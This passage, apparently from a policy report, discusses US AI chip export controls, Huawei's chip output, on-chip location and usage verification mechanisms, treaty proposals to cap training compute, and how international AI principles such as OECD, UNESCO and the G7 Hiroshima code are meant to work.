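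If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smuggling and other leaks have been a major source of Chinese compute and have undone a good part of what the controls were meant to achieve. But a developer that relies on smugglers pays more, cannot plan its purchases and gets no support from Nvidia when something breaks.

### How far can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Combining both differences, the paper puts Huawei's total compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

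David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of American output. Somala and Bye's figures imply a little over 200,000. The disagreement is mostly about how many chips Huawei can make. On either estimate, Huawei, China's largest supplier, is very far behind.

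The export controls are an important cause of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's partner, TSMC. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips, linking thousands of them together and eventually stacking them in layers. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

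In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the working buildings hold about 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

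The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so if the figure for Colossus 2 stays the same, Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 12% of its capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But comparing individual sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total capacity. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang gives a much smaller gap for the countries as a whole, putting American computing capacity at about seven times China's.

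Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to Huawei. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Handling live traffic means running a finished model, which is easier to move to new hardware than a large training run. DeepSeek also published the code, so other companies can make the same move more easily. Their main difficulty will be getting the chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply.

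### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, argued that the controls had achieved limited success and spurred China to build its own industry. Chinese companies trained models in public clouds where they could, and otherwise developed private systems with Huawei. A year later, RAND accepted that the controls had gaps and that officials had acted late, but concluded that the added costs had substantially slowed Chinese progress in both AI and chips.

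As ITIF points out, without the controls many Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia chips, and Huawei would have had fewer customers and less money for research. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so further demand does little for it now. It lacks manufacturing capacity, which the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit. So far the controls have given China a stronger motive to make chips while keeping it from making enough. This could change after 2030, when Somala and Bye think Chinese versions of the most advanced machines might become available.

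The controls affect Chinese companies' models less than their supply of chips. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine. According to RAND, a large gap in compute can produce such a small gap in models because a company can usually gather enough chips for one important training run. A whole industry also needs chips for experiments and for millions of users, so the controls mainly limit how many models Chinese companies can try out and how many customers they can serve.

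Export controls explain only part of the gap between Chinese and American developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers would have bought far fewer than American companies.

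### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

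The American rule on renting could make the draft matter more. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and to run their finished models overseas. The work of running a model can be split among many small, separate sites, which makes it easier to stay below the American limit. But a developer has to send its model abroad to do this, and under the draft it would need Beijing's permission if the model is restricted.

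### Fewer chips do not make a model safer

No American licence condition concerns the safety of the models the buyer will train. A Chinese developer cannot earn a licence by improving its safeguards or letting outsiders test its models, so the controls give it no reason to do either.

Export controls can still reduce risk by delaying the developers they target. In AISI's cyber tests, Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap gives companies that know what the closed models can do a chance to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Each extra month of delay helps if companies use it to make those repairs.

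A shortage of chips might also make models less safe. Safety testing uses compute, and a developer that is short of chips may be tempted to cut testing first. A developer that cannot serve many customers from its own servers also has a stronger reason to publish its model's weights so that others can run it, and it cannot undo that release. There is little direct evidence of how often either happens.

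The American government could tie the two aims together by making some licences depend on safety tests. Its January 2026 rule already requires an independent laboratory to check the goods before they leave the country, but the laboratory checks only the chips.

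## Could chips report or limit how they are used?

American officials can have a chip tested before it leaves the country, but afterwards they rely mostly on paperwork, tips and occasional visits to learn where it is and who uses it. Some researchers and legislators want the chip itself to provide that information. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Such features are common in other products. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS (2024).

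### Which mechanisms exist?

Ansari sorts 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already work. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no new research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Several of the 20, such as export controls and inspections, need no special chip features. The table covers the main ones that do.

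| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed proof of a chip's identity and software** | A feature of Nvidia's H100, sold for cloud security | Near-term for commercial uses; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| **Location checks by signal delay** | A prototype on H100s; Nvidia also has a tool that lets customers verify location | Near-term |
| **Secure count of a chip's operations** | Ordinary counters on the H100, built for debugging | Requires R&D |
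| **Proof of how a model was trained** | Early protocols | Requires R&D |
| **FlexHEG, a supervising processor beside each chip** | A design on paper | Requires R&D |
| **Off-switches built into the chip** | A design on paper | Requires R&D |
| **Joint approval of training runs by several governments** | A concept | Speculative |

National regulators can get a long way with cloud companies' records and customer checks, but an international treaty would need the least mature mechanisms.

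These mechanisms are so little used that there is almost no evidence of how AI developers respond to them. There is no public account of a developer changing what it trained, or where, because of a chip feature. The arguments for the mechanisms are about what engineers could build and what that might deter.

### Checking location by the speed of light

In a location check by signal delay, a trusted server at a known place sends a short message to a chip, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. The server measures the time between the two. No signal can outrun light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

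maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

300 × 5 = 1,500 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The reply time doesn't show the chip's exact location, but an export official may need to know only that the chip isn't in China.

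A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the message may have taken a roundabout route through a busy network. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests treating any chip that misses a set time limit as possibly being in a forbidden place. But from some trials with real network delays, it estimates that chips in permitted places would often miss a limit based on the speed of light, perhaps more than half the time. Using the speed of signals in optical fibre instead, about 200 km per millisecond, would cut the circle to 1,000 km and let more of these chips pass, but a chip with an unusually fast connection could then pass while outside the circle.

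Confirming which country a chip is in is much harder near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need a reply within about two-thirds of a millisecond, and network equipment can use up much of that time. Combining measurements from several servers narrows the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a rented cloud machine against 11 false data centre locations around the world. The delays ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true site. The result is useful given how little the test requires, but it covers only one machine, whose operator was not trying to deceive anyone.

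Determined owners can interfere with the timing or attack the servers, and a chip stored in a warehouse cannot respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends using delay checks as a first alarm, followed by video or physical inspections. It also recommends a central register of chips and their approved locations. Without one, officials would have trouble noticing that a chip had stopped responding, which is what a smuggled chip is most likely to do.

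Inspections have weaknesses too. An American indictment of 2026 alleges that smugglers put dummy servers with false labels in front of inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald also rate highly a simpler check, in which an owner receives a surprise request to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, rates postal checks less highly. It considers delay checks and physical inspections the most feasible methods, though it would at first let companies choose their form of location check. In Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, describes a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them.

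CSET nevertheless warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. This expectation seems right. Checks that catch careless smugglers and make others spend more would still improve on a system that often loses track of a chip after its first sale.

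### Nvidia's tool

Nvidia introduced location software in December 2025 as part of Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to manage their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

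Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a little under 2% of the roughly 6 million it was expected to make in 2026. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and that CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the system Nvidia has been developing uses servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in checks that reassure Congress without deterring buyers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run such servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

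### What a signed report contains, and who reads it

Location checks require the chip to prove its identity. Each H100 has a secret key fused into it at the factory and starts up using only firmware that carries a valid signature. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the chip's identity and a description of the software it is running, all signed with the secret key. The verifier can confirm the signature without knowing the key. Because the number is new, the owner cannot pass off an old report as current.

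The reader of a chip's report today is usually a cloud customer who wants to know that a rented machine is genuine and that its operator cannot spy on the work. Under compute rules, the reader would be a regulator or an inspector from another country, and the report would also have to cover the chip's workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, proposes reports that show how much compute a training run used, which could include the size of the job or the hours of operation. The reports are meant to preserve privacy, so the reader would not need to see the model or the data.

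This could help a domestic regulator considerably, since the regulator could check developers' own compute totals against signed counts from the chips. Ansari lists other claims a developer might prove this way, for example that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it left a banned dataset out of training.

But proving which chip is running is much easier than proving what it is doing. The H100 counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and they are not secure enough to convince a suspicious regulator. In the versions Ansari surveyed, the secure mode that produces signed reports worked on only one chip at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Someone has to add up the reports from all of them without missing chips or counting the same work twice.

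Inspectors could also check a training run afterwards. The developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data the model was trained on next. The chips would store a "hash" of each saved copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. An inspector could later repeat a small part of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Ansari notes that nobody has yet shown such a protocol to be both secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

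### Chips that would run only within agreed rules

The most ambitious of these proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, describes a design that puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

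Suppose several governments agree on a limit for training runs. They would approve rules written as signed software, which the guarantee processor would load. During training, the processor would count the chip's operations and keep a running total for the whole job, without counting work twice. Because it sits between the chip and the outside world, it could encrypt and sign the data that passes between chips, so that the total follows the work from one chip to another. If the job reached the limit, the processor would stop it. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the processor to erase the secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

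The guarantees are called "flexible" because their rules could change without new hardware. The governments could also issue operating licences that expire unless all the governments, or a majority, renew them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both building the system into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues as "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though early versions may have to compromise on security, and a high standard of physical security could take several years. They also concede that their original idea of fully automatic compliance checks on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. No published work shows how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

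Simpler designs would limit a chip without examining its work. A RAND report that Ansari summarises describes "offline licensing", in which a chip falls to 1% of normal performance when its licence runs out. Intel has already used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Another design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each of which needs regular permission to keep working. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

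### Tamper-proof chips or evidence of tampering?

A chip that enforces rules has to resist tampering by its owner, who may have years to work on it. The RAND report found that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack, and called for more research into whether any such mechanism would stay secure if an adversary had the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes hardware that responds to an attack, for instance by erasing its secrets, from hardware that only shows damage afterwards. It found little evidence that either works well in practice on AI chips.

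Ansari thinks that evidence of tampering is the more sensible goal. Most companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty would try to get round the software, and existing protections can make that expensive. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. If tampering leaves marks, inspectors who open a random sample of chips have a good chance of discovering a large operation. The model is nuclear inspection, where seals and cameras make cheating likely to be discovered but do not physically prevent it.

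This argument works best under a treaty, because the inspectors would have a right to see the chips. It is much weaker for export controls, because American officials will never get to examine a smuggled chip in China and so can't see whether its seal is broken. Ansari also considers a different attack by governments more serious, in which someone plants a weakness in every chip of a given type during design or manufacture.

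### Capping training by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, proposes a strict treaty that would require verifying the size of training runs. The treaty would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 took about three times the maximum.

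These limits are so low that small groups of chips could reach them. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier example, would need about 29,000 days to perform 10^24 operations. So 290 chips could reach the ban in 100 days, and three chips could reach the monitoring threshold in the same time. Watching only large data centres would miss many of the runs that the treaty covers, so inspectors would need to account for nearly every advanced AI chip.

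The proposed treaty would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. They would begin by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Interviews and whistleblowers would provide further checks. Countries that did not join could face sanctions and visa bans. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a good enough algorithm would make a limit on compute ineffective.

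Inspectors could start with methods they have now, and better hardware would make their work less intrusive. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, since nobody could verify what they were doing. Working verification tools would let them reopen to serve customers. This is a good reason to develop the tools before any treaty exists, because governments are more likely to accept a limit on training if they don't have to switch off services people already use.

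The tools may arrive late, though. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years before enough chips have them. Meanwhile, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between distant sites. Those models are small, but if the method becomes practical for frontier models, inspectors will find it harder to spot a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that strong flexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

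### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Chinese officials worry that American chips contain such features. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20 chip in 2025, saying that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

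Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require location checks or inventories, say they agree with Nvidia's slogan. Their campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, argues that software which only measures a signal's travel time is not a backdoor, because the chip's owner controls it and knows it is there. Such software could not switch the chip off or show anyone what the chip was computing. The page quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

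For location checks, the supporters have the better argument. But they go too far in claiming that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the clause they quote, nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A company could still install one, and a later law could require it. The objection is also much stronger against other proposals. Off-switches and expiring licences are kill switches by design, and flexHEG would allow them too. IAPS mentions that regulators could eventually disable chips that fail a location check. A buyer in another country may reasonably fear that location checks will lead to kill switches.

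In response to privacy concerns, the campaign page says that location data would go to companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about what the chip is doing than its location to within about 50 miles. Reports on workloads would be more sensitive, because even if they didn't reveal the model itself, a rival could learn a lot from when a company began a very large training run.

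The danger of abuse by states is harder to address. Most advanced AI chips come from American designers, so a remote off-switch could give the US government power over hospitals, banks and laboratories in other countries. Petrie and colleagues would divide that power by requiring several governments to consent, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls inside chips would damage global trust in American technology. Supporters of the bill argue that location checks would increase exports, because officials who can track chips have less reason to block sales to whole regions. This depends on officials relaxing other restrictions, which the bill's supporters cannot guarantee.

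Industry groups also doubt that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* likewise argues that the plan does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. Nvidia seems less doubtful. It has said that location software is "technically feasible to develop", and Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet its requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

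Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the firmware at under $1 million and that of the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the black-market price of five racks of Nvidia's B300 chips. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Nobody can give a comparable figure for flexHEG until someone builds it.

Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, so their chips cannot respond to a server. The bill allows on-site audits or inventories instead. Rehman points out that it calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, which could give an owner time to hide a problem. The Commerce Department could correct this when it writes the detailed rules.

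Chips already sold are a bigger difficulty. Owners can add location software to many of them through an update, but an owner with something to hide has a strong reason not to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also doubts that the H100 can securely prevent its owner from reinstalling older firmware, so reliable checks might need new chips. The bill would apply to chips when a company exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, so a chip already smuggled to its final user in China could stay there unreported for the rest of its working life.

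## What do AI principles say, and how are they supposed to work?

Unlike checks on chips, AI principles don't require signed reports or sealed processors. Governments can agree on a text without settling how to enforce it, so there are many texts. Four are especially useful to compare: the Asilomar principles, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

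| Text | Who wrote it | Who should follow it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar, 2017** | Participants in a conference | Researchers and developers | 23 short aims |
| **OECD, 2019, revised 2023 and 2024** | Mostly wealthy democracies | Adhering governments, and everyone who builds or runs AI | Five values and five policy recommendations |
| **UNESCO, 2021** | 193 member states | Governments first, then companies and others | Four values, ten principles and policy advice |
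| **G7 Hiroshima code, 2023** | Seven governments | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | Eleven actions |

The Asilomar organisers kept only the aims that at least 90% of participants supported, which helps explain why few of them are specific. The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures. The list covers dangers that governments hardly discussed in 2017, such as competing developers cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed it in a resolution in 2018.

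More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities helped prepare the OECD text. Within weeks of its adoption, the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. In 2024 the OECD added provisions on disinformation, misuse and the environment, and another that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously.

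UNESCO's recommendation is the broadest. In a few places it comes close to an outright ban, for instance on using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens by their behaviour. UNESCO emphasises that all 193 member states adopted it in 2021, but the United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

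The G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced systems. G7 leaders agreed to it and a set of guiding principles on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the AI policy group CAIDP. Its eleven actions include outside testing, protecting model weights from theft and sharing information about incidents. Under the code, developers should test for risks including help with weapons and models that copy themselves.

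### Who signed the summit declarations?

Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Every government at the summit signed, including the United States and China.

That unity did not last. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed statement by ministers. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

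In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and international bodies, this time including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

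More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It described voluntary initiatives and contained no firm safety commitments, whereas the Bletchley declaration had at least named a specific danger. The United States and Britain probably returned as signatories partly because the New Delhi declaration required so little of them.

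### Agreement on words, disagreement on duties

For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and coded the ethical principles in each. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

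Transparency, the most common theme, shows how large these differences can be. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to help decide on loans and turns down an applicant.

Under the Asilomar principles, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. If the refusal counts as harm, the developer must have built a model whose decisions someone can explain. Nobody has to publish anything or inform the applicant. A separate principle requires explanations, but only for judicial decisions. The Asilomar principles are in one way the most demanding of the texts, because researchers still cannot reliably explain why a large neural network produced a particular answer.

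The OECD version gives the applicant more. The bank and the developer should tell the applicant that AI was involved and provide the information needed to challenge the result. "Where feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain language which data and factors led to it. The bank and the developer will judge what is feasible, so they have a lot of discretion over whether to give this explanation.

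Under the G7 code, the developer should publish a report with every significant new release, covering the model's abilities and limits, safety evaluations, risks of bias and the results of attacks by testers. The code would not directly help this applicant.

A developer could therefore publish an excellent report under the G7 code without giving the applicant any explanation. UNESCO's text would go further than any of these by giving the applicant a chance to ask for reasons and have a member of staff review the decision. If human rights were seriously at risk, transparency might also require sharing code or datasets.

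Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, had already called Asilomar's two transparency principles "much too narrow". He argued that many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so explanations after harm or in court would not be enough. The G7's reports are closer to what he wanted, though they cover what a model can do more than why its developer built it.

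### How a definition became law

A non-binding text has its clearest effect when lawmakers copy from it, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had defined AI partly by a list of techniques. The list included statistical methods that companies had used for decades, so critics feared that the law would cover ordinary software.

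On 8 November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to mean a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and the word "content" makes it clear that text and image generators count. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Act contains the revised definition, according to *OECD updates AI principles*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU rearranged the parts about autonomy and about systems that adapt after deployment, but kept most of the wording.

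The word "infers" now has legal consequences because, according to the Act's introductory text, the definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A company whose product does nothing else can therefore avoid the Act's duties altogether. The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses a very similar definition. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, describes the principles as a blueprint for "global interoperability", meaning that rules in different countries should work together. A company that sells in several markets can at least start from one idea of what counts as AI.

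This is strong evidence that a principle can shape legislation, although the influence probably ran both ways. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and the OECD attributes the timing of its revision to a "window of opportunity" in 2023, which may well refer to the negotiations in Brussels. The case also concerns the definition of an AI system, which was much easier to agree on than developers' obligations.

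### Governments reviewing one another

Governments can also put pressure on each other by reporting on what they have done. The OECD's digital policy committee, on which the member governments sit, must report to the OECD's council on how countries are carrying out the recommendation. In the first of these reports, OECD (2024), the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy, but that parts of it needed updating. The OECD then revised it in 2024.

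The next report is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. Reports ten years apart could miss several generations of AI models. Chatbots based on large language models, for example, did not exist in 2016.

UNESCO's members have a similar duty. The recommendation is not binding, but states must report on its implementation at set intervals, according to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO. A government can meet this duty by reporting that it has done nothing. Peer review may still help officials who want to act, by giving them examples to copy and a deadline to cite to their ministers. It has little direct effect on frontier developers because it covers governments, not companies.

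### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 promised in its code to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it, and gave the job to the OECD. The result is a voluntary questionnaire, launched on 7 February 2025, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its seven themes are risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD accepts reports at any time and encourages participants to update theirs every year.

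By April 2025, 19 organisations had submitted reports. The working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analyses 20, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. CAIDP names 17 early participants, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven Japanese companies such as NTT and SoftBank, and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on that list. The countries the OECD mentions for the first 19 do not include France, Italy or Britain, all G7 members.

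These organisations' disclosures were uneven, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. All of them described several layers of protection against risk, such as secure testing environments and live monitoring. Several used AI tools to test other AI systems. Companies with consumer products often published detailed model reports, while those selling to businesses tended to share the information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies had made much progress with watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. The OECD also says that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards.

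OECD (2025) concluded from the reports that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That is a generous reading, because the organisations were describing their own work. It is easier to believe participants' more modest claims that the exercise helped them coordinate their departments, clarify who was responsible for what, and compare themselves with others.

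The framework is supposed to put pressure on companies by making them easy to compare, so that one that discloses less than its rivals looks bad. This works only if the answers are comparable and someone reads them. Participants suggested drop-down menus and clearer guidance to make the answers more consistent. The OECD has since released a second version meant to attract a wider range of organisations, and its next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. Attracting more participants is worthwhile, but a standard set of questions on frontier models would probably do more to expose a developer with poor practices. Companies that stay out face no penalty and have so far received little public criticism.

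### Staff, buyers and investors

People inside and around a company can also cite its published principles. Google published its AI principles after pressure from staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google then decided not to renew the contract, and its new principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in 2025.

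Buyers may have more leverage, because they can refuse to sign a contract. The Hiroshima reports describe private disclosures to business clients, which suggests that some buyers ask about risk. A large customer can also turn a general aim such as fairness into a specific contractual test, which makes it enforceable. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

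Investors have mostly asked companies for information. In 2024 a trade union federation asked Apple's shareholders to vote on a proposal for the company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed but received more than a third of the vote, a large share for a resolution that management opposed. The result may have encouraged other companies to publish something, but it is stronger evidence that investors want disclosure than that they care what the guidelines contain.

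### Why medicine is a misleading model

Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, in which doctors try to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks the conditions that make such principles work in medicine.

Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI engineer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its product affects. Medicine also has a long history of working out what good practice means in particular cases, and hospitals have tested ways to apply it, such as ethics committees. When Mittelstadt wrote, AI developers had few proven methods of turning a principle into a design decision.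 Finally, patients can sue a doctor who behaves badly, and the doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas AI engineers have no licence that can be taken away.

He also warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and ethical disagreement. In the loan example, an applicant and a developer could both favour transparency but want completely different things.

Part of Mittelstadt's argument is out of date, because frontier developers now share some methods, including red-teaming, system cards and safety frameworks, that are much more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. His points about conflicting interests and accountability still hold. He proposed several remedies rather than dismissing principles as useless. One was to license developers of high-risk AI, which would add the legal sanction that principles lack.

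### Do principles put off regulation?

A harsher criticism is that companies support principles to avoid laws. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019, after serving on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. The final text called them "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing" and blamed industry's dominance of the group.

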